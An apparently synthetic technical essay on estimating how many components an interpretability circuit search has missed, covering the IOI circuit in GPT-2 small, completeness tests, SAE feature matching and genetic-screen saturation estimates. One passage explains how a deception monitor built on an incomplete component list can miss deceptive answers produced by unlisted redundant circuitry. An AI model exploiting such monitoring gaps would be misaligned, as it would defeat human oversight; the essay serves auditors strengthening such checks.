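# Estimating how much of a behavior's mechanism an interpretability search has missed

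## What a search can miss, and what is to be estimated

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behavior through the computation inside it. In a typical study, researchers pick one behavior, such as refusing a harmful request, and search for the parts of the network that drive it. They have good ways to test whether the parts they find matter, but much weaker ways to tell how many parts they missed, or how much of the behavior the missing parts produce.

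### Components, ablation and patching

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long row of numbers, for each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it the output of the layer's attention heads and the output of a feed-forward block, or MLP. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write this as h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l), where h is the residual stream, a is the attention output, f is the MLP output and l is the layer number. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. A neuron in an MLP works within a single position, where it adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron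 Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

Heads and neurons are part of the network's architecture, but features come from a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to express the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the famous case of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A component is a countable part of the network at whichever of these levels the researcher has chosen.

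Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative and seeing how the behavior changes. The replacement can be zero or the component's average over many inputs. In activation patching, it is the component's value on a contrasting input, such as the same sentence with a different name. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, which is slow when there are millions of features. Attribution patching approximates the effect of each patch by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output, so one backward pass scores every component.

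Any procedure that returns a list of components in this way is a search, and the components and their connections form a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit operationally, as a sparse subset that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance under a specified intervention and evaluation procedure. The intervention must be specified because a different ablation can give a different circuit.

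### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

A much-studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. The paper measures performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name (here "Mary") minus that of the other name ("John"). The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

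Their search began at the output and worked backward. For each head, they replaced its activation with the one from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct path from that head to the logits, and measured the change in logit difference. A few heads in the last layers had a large effect. The researchers then looked for the heads that feed into those, and continued back toward the input. The search ended with 26 heads, which together find the names in the sentence, discard the repeated one and output the other.

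| Class of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route, through the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
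| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

This list contains only heads. Wang and colleagues did not search the MLPs, although the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer. Even when a search covers only heads and their connections, its result depends on the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a rerun of the IOI search under thousands of combinations of defensible settings. Under one threshold rule, no circuit qualified in 8,279 of 15,840 cases.

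### Faithful and still incomplete

Wang and colleagues write F(M) for the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(C) for the average when they mean-ablate everything outside the circuit C. They take the means from the sentences with three unrelated names, so the ablation removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar. A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the F(M) of 3.56, so the circuit alone achieves 87% of the model's performance.

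The remaining 13% does not measure how much the search missed, as a toy case from the same paper shows. Suppose that a model contains two identical sub-circuits, C1 and C2, and combines their outputs with OR, so that either one alone produces the full behavior. Someone who finds only C1 will measure F(C1) = F(M), which is perfect faithfulness, despite having missed half of the mechanism.

Ordinary searches are prone to this mistake. Nobody can enumerate all possible circuits in a large model, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out, so existing methods judge components one at a time, and ablating C1 changes nothing while C2 is running. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works out how this affects different kinds of search. A greedy search ablates C1, finds no effect and discards it permanently. Ablating C2 then has a large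 effect, so the search keeps C2. Which half it keeps depends only on the order of testing. A gradient method finds neither half. Patching in the opposite direction, by restoring original activations to a run on the contrasting input, recovers both halves of an OR but misses components that work only jointly, by AND.

Chen and colleagues then combined the two directions and tested the combined search on IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small, comparing circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing the ordinary one, so the combined search had found more of what the model uses. The two kinds of circuit scored about the same on faithfulness. The ordinary searches were also less repeatable. With one method, two ordinary IOI circuits of 1,000 connections from different random seeds differed in about 90 more connections,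 on average, than two combined circuits did.

Besides redundant components, a search can miss components that work against the behavior, as the two negative name movers do. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that automated searches systematically miss such opposing components. Even when a search measured the model's whole output distribution, it found them only at very small thresholds, where a search keeps connections with tiny effects.

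Wang and colleagues answered the OR problem with a second criterion, completeness. For every subset K of the circuit C,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.

The circuit and the model should perform similarly when the same components are removed from both. In the toy case, suppose the circuit is C1 and K is all of C1. The circuit without K is empty and scores roughly zero, whereas the model without K still has C2 and scores as well as before. This gap is as large as it can be, and it shows that the circuit omits C2.

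Checking every subset would take too long. A list of 26 heads has 2^26 subsets, about 67 million, which would take two years at one second each, and a list of 100 features has about 10^30. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only some subsets. Removing ten random subsets gave small gaps, and so did removing whole classes of heads, which suggested that the circuit was complete. Then they built subsets greedily, adding at each step the head that widened the gap most, and reached a gap of 3.09. That is 87% of the full model's logit difference (by coincidence the same percentage as the faithfulness result), so the same damage can disable the circuit but leave the model with most of its performance, or the reverse.

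They ran the same tests on a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few weaker ones. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full list, so faithfulness alone would favor the circuit with half the heads. Similarly, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that faithfulness favored the worse of two circuits in 13% to 24% of pairs. Removing heads at random or by class did show that the naive circuit was less complete, but the greedy subsets produced similarly large gaps in both circuits.

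Even with a full check, an auditor would not know how many components the search missed. A large gap is evidence only that something outside the list can produce the behavior.

### Fraction found and missing effect

There are two quantities to estimate. The fraction found is the number of components the search listed divided by the total number of components that meet the stated definition. The missing effect is the share of the behavior that the unlisted components account for.

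Suppose that ten heads raise a logit difference from 0 to 3.6 and that their contributions add up. Nine of them contribute 0.2 each, and the tenth contributes the other 1.8. A search that returns only the nine small heads has found 90% of the components but 50% of the effect. Simple ablation on typical inputs would find the large head first, so missing it would take some special reason, such as the head acting only on a kind of sentence that the search seldom sampled. It is more common for a search to find most of the effect but few of the components. If two heads contribute 1.7 each and eight others share the last 0.2, a search that stops after the two large ones has found 20% of the components and missed less than 6% of the effect.

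The number an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to predict the model's average behavior can afford to miss many components that each contribute very little. But an auditor who claims to have listed every component that can produce the behavior must find those too, because a component that contributes little on one input may contribute a great deal on another or after an intervention.

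Both the fraction found and the missing effect are hard to estimate. The fraction found is a measure of recall, and its denominator is unknown in any natural model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoids this problem by training a model to implement a known IOI circuit, so that a search can be scored against the truth. The missing effect can be measured by ablation, but in the OR case the result depends on the test. If only C1 is kept, the model loses nothing, so the missing effect appears to be 0%. If C1 is removed, the model also loses nothing, so C2 appears to carry 100%. Shares of an effect sum to the whole only when the components' effects are additive, so anyone reporting a missing effect has to say which of the two tests they used.

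### Why the remainder matters for refusal and deception

With IOI, an incomplete list is a scientific shortcoming. It matters more when a developer bases a safety claim on the list, for example that the company has found the components behind deceptive answers and now monitors or suppresses them. If an unlisted component such as C2 can produce the behavior by itself, the claim fails, because the monitor doesn't detect deceptive answers that C2 produces.

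Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions, all correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, because the model withheld correct answers. They traced this to an interaction between features for harm and for refusal, and suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. That recovers about 87% of the loss, and the other 13% could come from one more feature or from fifty. Steering of this kind can also push a feature outside its normal range, so the 87% may overstate that feature's ordinary role.

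Auditors should not count on the large laboratories to supply complete lists soon. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand neural networks' mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The shift came partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes inspecting their internals more urgent. Smith and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is hopeful about the older aim and holds that most neurons, even in very large models, are now understandable. If so, each neuron on a list would be easier to interpret, but auditors still wouldn't know which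 neurons were missing from it.

Other fields have long had to estimate what a search did not find. Geneticists who mutate organisms at random count how often each gene has turned up to estimate how many genes have not turned up yet. Ecologists mark the animals they catch and estimate the population's size from how many marked animals they catch again. In software testing, *STADS* (2018) treats the discoveries of a testing campaign as species and uses Chao2, an estimator from ecology, to get a lower bound on their total number.

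Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for the components of a circuit. The nearest work is *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which treats a component's importance as a quantity that researchers estimate from a finite sample of prompts, and observes that they seldom report the uncertainty. It addresses how much a circuit would vary from sample to sample, not how many components every sample has missed. Applying the genetic and ecological methods to neural networks is therefore a proposal, and some of their assumptions look doubtful. Catching one animal does not normally cause another to take its place, but ablating three name movers in GPT-2 small causes other heads to compensate.

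## Defining the components to be counted and matching them across searches

An auditor counting the components behind a behavior has to define what counts as one component and when two searches have found the same one, questions that ecologists seldom face when they tag fish. Different definitions give different totals, so before the search the auditor has to choose a unit, the smallest effect that counts, a type of ablation, a set of inputs and a rule for matching components across searches.

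### Unit, threshold, ablation and inputs

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but 36,864 MLP neurons, so the choice of unit alone can change a total by a factor of hundreds. It also changes what the total means. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits for different tasks overlap substantially when the units are whole heads and MLP blocks, because the circuits consist largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits of neurons take up a much smaller fraction of the model. A search could find every MLP block that contributes to refusal and still miss most of the neurons in those blocks that contribute to it.

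Almost any component has some effect on almost any behavior, so the total number of components also depends on the smallest effect that counts. Suppose someone has ablated each head of a 144-head model and the effects add up. Four heads each account for 15% of the behavior, ten for 2% each, thirty for 0.5% each and the other hundred for 0.05% each. A search has found all four of the strongest heads, eight of the next ten, six of the next thirty and none of the remaining hundred.

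| Smallest effect that counts | Heads that qualify | Qualifying heads found | Fraction found | Effect of qualifying heads not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 14 | 12 | 86% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 44 | 18 | 41% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 144 | 18 | 12.5% | 21% |

The fraction found falls from 100% to 12.5% as the threshold drops, even though the search is the same in every row. At the lowest threshold every head in the model qualifies, so the count no longer distinguishes heads that matter to the behavior from those that don't. The missing effect levels off sooner because the hundred weakest heads together account for only 5% of the effect. The threshold should also be larger than the measurement noise. If a head's measured effect varies by 0.3% from one sample of prompts to the next, some heads will pass a 0.1% threshold by chance.

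The type of ablation can determine whether a component qualifies. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to the opposite conclusion about them from replacing their values with those from other inputs. The choice of inputs can also change which components qualify, even within one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits in Qwen2.5-7B for variants of a task that differ in position. The overlap between the circuits' connections was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighboring positions but 0.41 for the first and eighth positions.

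### Matching features between dictionaries

Head 6 of layer 9 is the same set of weights in every search of the same model, so two searches that both list it have found the same component. Neurons have fixed identities for the same reason. SAE features do not, because they come from a separate training run. Shuffling them doesn't change what the SAE computes, so feature 5,000 in one SAE has no special relation to feature 5,000 in another.

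An auditor can avoid the problem by using a single dictionary for every search. Each feature then keeps the same index, but the total includes only the qualifying features in that dictionary and omits any the dictionary failed to learn. To draw conclusions about the model's own features, the auditor has to compare dictionaries, which requires a matching rule.

The usual rule matches features by comparing their directions. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.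 They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Their SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set the starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for an MLP of the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of features with a match rose only slowly as seeds were added. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

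Many of these unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated place and institution names in legal citations, and an automatically written description of it predicted its activations well. The closest feature in the other dictionary responded to punctuation, so anyone who had trained only that dictionary would have missed this one.

### What raises and lowers the overlap

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those that allow more features to be active at once. Longer training increased overlap. An older design that penalizes the sum of the activations also produced more overlap than TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations.

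Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, judged by decoder direction alone. About 10% of features were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of runs. An older dictionary design reduced the unstable share to 0.3%, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Training TopK for longer also helped, but about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

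Early increases in training data can greatly improve feature matching between dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although the dictionaries trained on less data already reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token one. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that two dictionaries contain the same features.

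The percentage of shared features can also rise because the dictionary has shrunk. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights and raised the strictly shared fraction of live features from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty killed most of the features, leaving about 1,700 of 16,384 in one configuration. The number of shared features there rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller proportional increase than the percentage showed.

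Dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of the archetypal SAE to shared initialization, though it reports that aligning each feature's encoder and decoder makes dictionaries more stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so matches within that collection may overstate how well independent runs would agree.

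The matching rule can change the measured overlap as much as any of these training choices. For Ghosh and colleagues' 5-million-token dictionary, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner for 67% of features, but only 2% also passed the 0.7 cut-off. On a toy image task, Jedryszek and Crook found that 48% of features had some counterpart above 0.7 but only 1.7% met the strict rule. Average similarity can also obscure how many features matched. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, compared dictionaries of different sizes and found a mean best-match cosine of about 0.90 in deeper layers, where only 55% to 65% of features had a match above 0.9. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should make consistent features a priority, reports an average correlation of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries, which doesn't mean that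 80% of the features matched.

### Similar directions, different effects

Two features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity can still do different things. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish similarity in decoder direction, activation pattern and causal effect on the output. They prove that the first two can disagree completely. Two features can have the same direction but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together.

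Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested on two image models whether matched features from autoencoders trained with different seeds have similar causal effects. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random decoder directions.

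Li also gives a formula for the same error at the layer where the ablation happens:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the two activation patterns agree, and r is the ratio of their strengths. Two equally strong features (r = 1) with c = 0.95 but ρ = 0.6 have an error of 0.86, far above the limit of 0.25. If c is only 0.7, the usual cut-off for a match, the error is at least 0.51, even if the two features always activate in exact proportion. An auditor who cares about what a component does should either use a much higher cosine cut-off or test the effects directly.

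A strict one-to-one rule can also mislead, because some features may have no unique counterpart. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds lie in much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space. They reproduced this with synthetic data containing 80 ordinary features and 20 in a single plane. The ordinary features appeared in nearly every dictionary, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each dictionary covered the plane with different axes. One-to-one matching would count many features here as missed, though it might be more accurate to count the plane as one component.

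In the real dictionaries, the unstable features were also less active than the stable ones, and each mattered less. Ablating unstable features did less damage to the model's predictions than ablating a quarter as many stable ones. A threshold on effect size would remove many unstable features from the count, although a feature with a weak average effect may still have a strong effect on rare inputs.

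### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes are also hard to compare, because one feature in a small dictionary can correspond to several in a larger one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) explains this feature splitting with the example of a model that represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. A dictionary with room for only one of these features learns a general pet feature. With room for two, it does best by learning "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature covers all pets. With room for three, it can learn all of the original features. The same part of the model therefore adds one, two or three components to the total, depending on the size of the dictionary.

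As dictionary size increased, coverage by the most general feature for text beginning with the letter "a" fell and then recovered. In a dictionary of 512 features, a single feature responded to between 88% and 100% of the examples in each of four groups, such as "ab" and "ap". With 2,048 features, the most general one responded to only 24% of the "ab" examples and 34% of the "ap" examples. With 131,072, a single feature again covered at least 93% of every group. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more features per input, so the splitting of general features into narrower ones may come largely from too tight a limit on how many can be active at once.

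In feature absorption, a general feature does not activate where a more specific one applies. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words starting with L that does not activate on "lion", because a separate lion feature activates instead. A search that uses the word "lion" might therefore miss the general feature.

One-to-one matching can fail when a feature splits, even if nothing is missing. In a simplified model by Suvorikova and colleagues, a feature splits into parts that take turns being active, and each part's activation similarity to the original is the square root of its share of the original's activation energy. With two equal parts, each has a similarity of 0.71, just above a 0.7 cut-off. With four, each has a similarity of 0.5, so none matches, although together they reproduce the original exactly. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore use a method called optimal transport to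 divide each feature's weight among several partners. An auditor can do the same or count a family of split features as one component. Otherwise one component appears to be several, which inflates a total estimated from overlap.

### Features too rare for the dictionary

Peng and colleagues' theory also addresses which features a limited dictionary leaves out. They assume that a model represents an input x as

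f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of A are the directions of M atomic features, and z(x) lists how strongly each one is present. At most K of them are active on any input. If the inputs are varied enough, these features are unique in the sense that any smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must use at least 2K features on some inputs.

In practice a dictionary may hold far fewer than M features. Rank the atomic features from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every feature after the m-th. The theorem, published in October 2026, guarantees that a well-trained dictionary of size m recovers every feature for which

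pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. To see what this implies, suppose that pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², which makes T(m) roughly proportional to 1/m, and that C is 1. The guarantee then covers the √m most common features, or 100 of them for a dictionary of 10,000. A dictionary a hundred times larger would be sure of only ten times as many. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and their simulated dictionaries recovered many more.

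The proof assumes that exactly K features are active on every input and that no feature always accompanies another, though a related theorem allows parent and child features such as "pet" and "dog". The tests used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries, and dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their features. Nobody has yet shown the same for the residual streams that circuit searches usually examine.

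These results are more encouraging than those of Paulo and Belrose, who concluded that dictionaries seem to diverge as they grow. The two studies are hard to compare directly, because Peng and colleagues varied size and data instead of the seed and accepted a match on decoder direction alone. The findings may still be compatible if larger dictionaries fill their extra entries with rarer features, because the theorem's guarantee is weakest for those.

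If the theory is roughly right, overlap between dictionaries is weak evidence of completeness. Suppose a model has 20,000 features and two dictionaries of 10,000 both recover the 9,000 most common. They share 90% of their contents, but each has missed at least half of the model's features, and largely the same ones. Training more dictionaries of the same size with different seeds would not reveal the gap. In an audit of deception, a feature that is active only in unusual circumstances may be too rare for any of the dictionaries to recover. How common a feature is depends on the dictionary's training data, so an auditor can improve the odds of recovering it by training on text in which the behavior occurs often, and by using a larger dictionary.

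### Whether the total has a fixed answer

There may be no single set of components to count. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines networks so small that the researchers could list their possible circuits. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In that network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behavior perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

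Larger networks have the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also reports 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that language models can have several faithful circuits for one task with little overlap between them. There are so many possible subsets of components that some very different ones must add up to almost the same output, and if the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference doesn't change that answer. In pretrained models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative neuron groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

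The question "how many components are in the circuit?" often has no single answer. An auditor can still ask how many heads lower the logit difference by at least 1% when each is mean-ablated alone on a stated set of prompts. Each head either passes or fails this test regardless of how many circuits exist, so the total is a definite number even if nobody knows it yet.

The next difficulty is choosing a test that fits the claim. In the earlier example of two identical sub-circuits joined by OR, ablating one component at a time gives a count of zero. Counting every component that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient circuit includes both sub-circuits, but counting only those that belong to all such circuits gives zero again. For a claim that no unlisted component can produce deceptive answers, the right definition is the one that includes both sub-circuits, though it is the hardest to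 check.

### What to write down before the search

An auditor who settles these definitions after seeing the results can make almost any search look complete. Li offers a useful precedent, having fixed the pass limit, the main controls and the planned comparisons before measuring the three test settings, and having marked every later analysis as post hoc. For a count of components, the record should contain:

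1. The behavior and how to score it, for example the logit difference between refusing and complying.
2. The unit and the full list of candidates, such as all 144 heads. For SAE features, add the exact dictionary, its size, seed and training data, and the limit on active features.
3. The smallest effect that counts, with the expected measurement noise, and whether components that work against the behavior qualify.
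4. The type of ablation, the source of any replacement values, and whether components are ablated singly or in groups.
5. The inputs, including how many there are, how the auditor will choose them and which kinds they leave out.
6. The matching rule: which similarity it uses (direction, activation or effect), the cut-off, and how to count a feature that has split.
7. A control for the matching rule, such as a dictionary with random directions, and the share of false matches that the auditor will tolerate.

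## Estimating the missing from how often each component was found

A search that has found most of its components five or six times each has probably found nearly all of them, while many more probably remain if it has found most of them only once. Geneticists quantified this decades ago because they needed to know when they could stop looking for genes.

### Counting hits in a genetic screen

Researchers use a genetic screen to find the genes behind a visible defect. They expose many organisms to radiation or a chemical that damages DNA at random places, pick out the few that show the defect, and work out which gene is damaged in each. Geneticists call each mutated version of a gene an allele, so a gene with five independent alleles was hit five times. As the screen nears saturation, almost every new mutant has damage in a gene the screen has already hit.

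Rahn-Lee, Byrne and colleagues (2015), in *A Genetic Strategy for Probing the Functional Diversity of Magnetosome Formation*, screened a bacterium that builds magnetite crystals, which make it line up with a magnetic field. The bacterium hardly takes up foreign DNA, so they couldn't delete its genes one at a time. Instead they mutated it with ultraviolet light or a chemical, at a dose that killed half the cells, and passed the survivors over a magnetized column that held back the magnetic ones. After four rounds, they identified the mutations in the cells that came through. Most of these cells had lost a large stretch of DNA, but 26 had a mutation in a single relevant gene, and these mutations fell in 10 different genes.

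A mutated cell keeps dividing, so one culture can contain many descendants of a single mutant. Counting each descendant as a separate hit would make a gene look thoroughly sampled when the screen had hit it only once. The researchers therefore analyzed one colony per culture and added a second only after checking that it carried a different mutation.

### The Poisson estimate

Suppose that there are G relevant genes, that every mutation is equally likely to land in any of them, and that the screen collects n mutations. A given gene escapes one mutation with probability 1 − 1/G and escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/G)ⁿ. When G is large, this is close to e^(−n/G). Writing m for the average number of mutations per gene, n/G, gives

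share of genes with no mutation = e^(−m)

This is the probability of zero events under the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. When genes average one mutation each, 37% have no mutations, and when they average three, 5% have none.

Rahn-Lee and colleagues took m = 26/10 = 2.6, which gives e^(−2.6) = 0.074. They concluded that they had identified 92.6% of the genes their method could detect.

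That figure is a little too high. The formula needs the average over all genes, including those with no mutations, but 2.6 is the average over the ten genes they found. Barrett (1980), in *The estimation of the number of mutationally silent loci in saturation-mapping experiments*, gives the correction. Only a share 1 − e^(−m) of the genes have any mutations, so the average among the found genes is

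m / (1 − e^(−m)) = 2.6

We can solve this by rewriting it as m = 2.6 × (1 − e^(−m)), substituting 2.6 for m on the right-hand side, and repeating with each result. The results are 2.41, 2.37 and 2.36, settling at about 2.35. The share missed is then e^(−2.35), or 9.5%. The ten genes found are the other 90.5%, which puts the total at about eleven, so the screen probably missed one.

The estimate of about one missed gene is an average. If eleven genes each have a 9.5% chance of being missed, a screen of this size finds all eleven about a third of the time and misses three or more about 8% of the time.

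Barrett tested the method on yearly counts of soldiers killed by horse kicks in each of ten Prussian army corps over twenty years. In 109 of the 200 counts, no soldiers were killed. Barrett hid these and estimated their number from the other 91. The estimate was 106, with a standard error of about 25.

Independent evidence indicates that the bacterial screen missed at least one gene. One mutant had lost a large region of DNA in which the screen had found only one gene. Putting that gene back hardly restored magnetism, so something else in the region must matter. The screen also didn't find three other genes that are important in related bacteria, which suggests that it may have missed more than one. The Poisson figure covers only genes that the method can detect. A mutation that slowed growth even slightly would have disappeared over the four rounds, and a gene with a working duplicate may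 show no defect when mutated alone.

### When some genes are easier to hit

Barrett lists the conditions for a Poisson distribution: mutations must be rare, the genes must be equal in size and equally easy to mutate, and the chemical must not favor some genes over others. Of these conditions, only the rarity of mutations is safe to assume.

In *Simulation and estimation of gene number in a biological pathway*, Tokunaga, Kokubu and colleagues (2014) show how much this matters in a pathway whose genes were already known. The pathway builds the GPI anchor, a molecule that fastens certain proteins to the outside of a cell. They used the chemical ENU to mutate mouse stem cells that had only one copy of each chromosome, so that a single mutation could disable a gene. Then they added a toxin that kills cells with working anchors. The surviving clones carried 115 alleles in 20 genes.

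That is an average of 5.75 per gene. If every gene were found at the same rate, the chance of missing any given one would be e^(−5.75), or 0.3%, and the expected number of missing genes would be less than 0.1. A geneticist who didn't know the pathway would therefore have declared the screen complete. But the pathway has 22 genes that such a screen should detect, and two of them, or 9%, had no alleles.

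Gene length explains part of the discrepancy. ENU mostly changes single letters of DNA, so a longer gene has more places where a mutation can damage it. Genes with longer coding sequences had more alleles (correlation 0.59). One of the two missing genes, *Pigy*, has the shortest coding sequence of the 22, at 213 letters against an average of about 1,090. A gene that short had only a 64% chance of turning up among 115 alleles. When Tokunaga and colleagues simulated the screen with hit rates proportional to length, the expected number of genes found reached 22 only after about 407 alleles, three and a half times as many as they had collected. Length does not explain the whole discrepancy, because the other missing gene has 741 letters and by length alone had about a 97% chance of appearing.

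At the other extreme, a few genes can account for most of the mutants. In one of the two cell lines, 53.6% of the mutants came from a single gene on the X chromosome. That gene produced no mutants in the other line, where the researchers had inserted spare copies of it beforehand. They left the gene out of the count of 22.

Geneticists call such genes hypermutable. Collins, Callicoat and colleagues (2012) discuss how to handle them in *A Germline Clone Screen on the X Chromosome Reveals Novel Meiotic Mutants*. They combined their results with those of three earlier screens for fruit fly genes that help chromosomes separate correctly when eggs form. The four screens had found 33 alleles in 11 genes on the X chromosome, an average of 3 per gene, which gives a saturation of 95%. But 13 of the alleles were in one gene, *mei-218*. Without it, the average falls to 2 (20 alleles in 10 genes) and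 the saturation to 86.5%. Many hits on one easy gene raise the average without making any other gene more likely to be found. Removing the easy gene isn't a satisfactory answer either, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge, because the researcher decides which genes count as hypermutable.

Unequal rates usually show up in the data. Barrett fitted the truncated Poisson distribution to several published fruit fly screens, and most of the larger samples did not fit. In the data that Hochman published in 1973, 36 genes had between 1 and 35 mutations each. The fitted distribution predicted about four genes with one or two mutations, but there were thirteen. Barrett concluded that such data cannot support an estimate of how many genes are missing, and saw no remedy except to collect mutants until no gene had only a few mutations.

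Later geneticists took a less drastic course and let the rate vary from gene to gene. A common choice is to assume that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. It has a mean m and a shape k, and a smaller k means more unequal rates. Averaging e^(−rate) over this distribution gives

share of genes with no mutation = (1 + m/k)^(−k)

The table shows the result for an average of three mutations per gene, counting all genes.

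| Shape k | Spread of the rates (standard deviation ÷ mean) | Genes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (equal rates) | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 38% |

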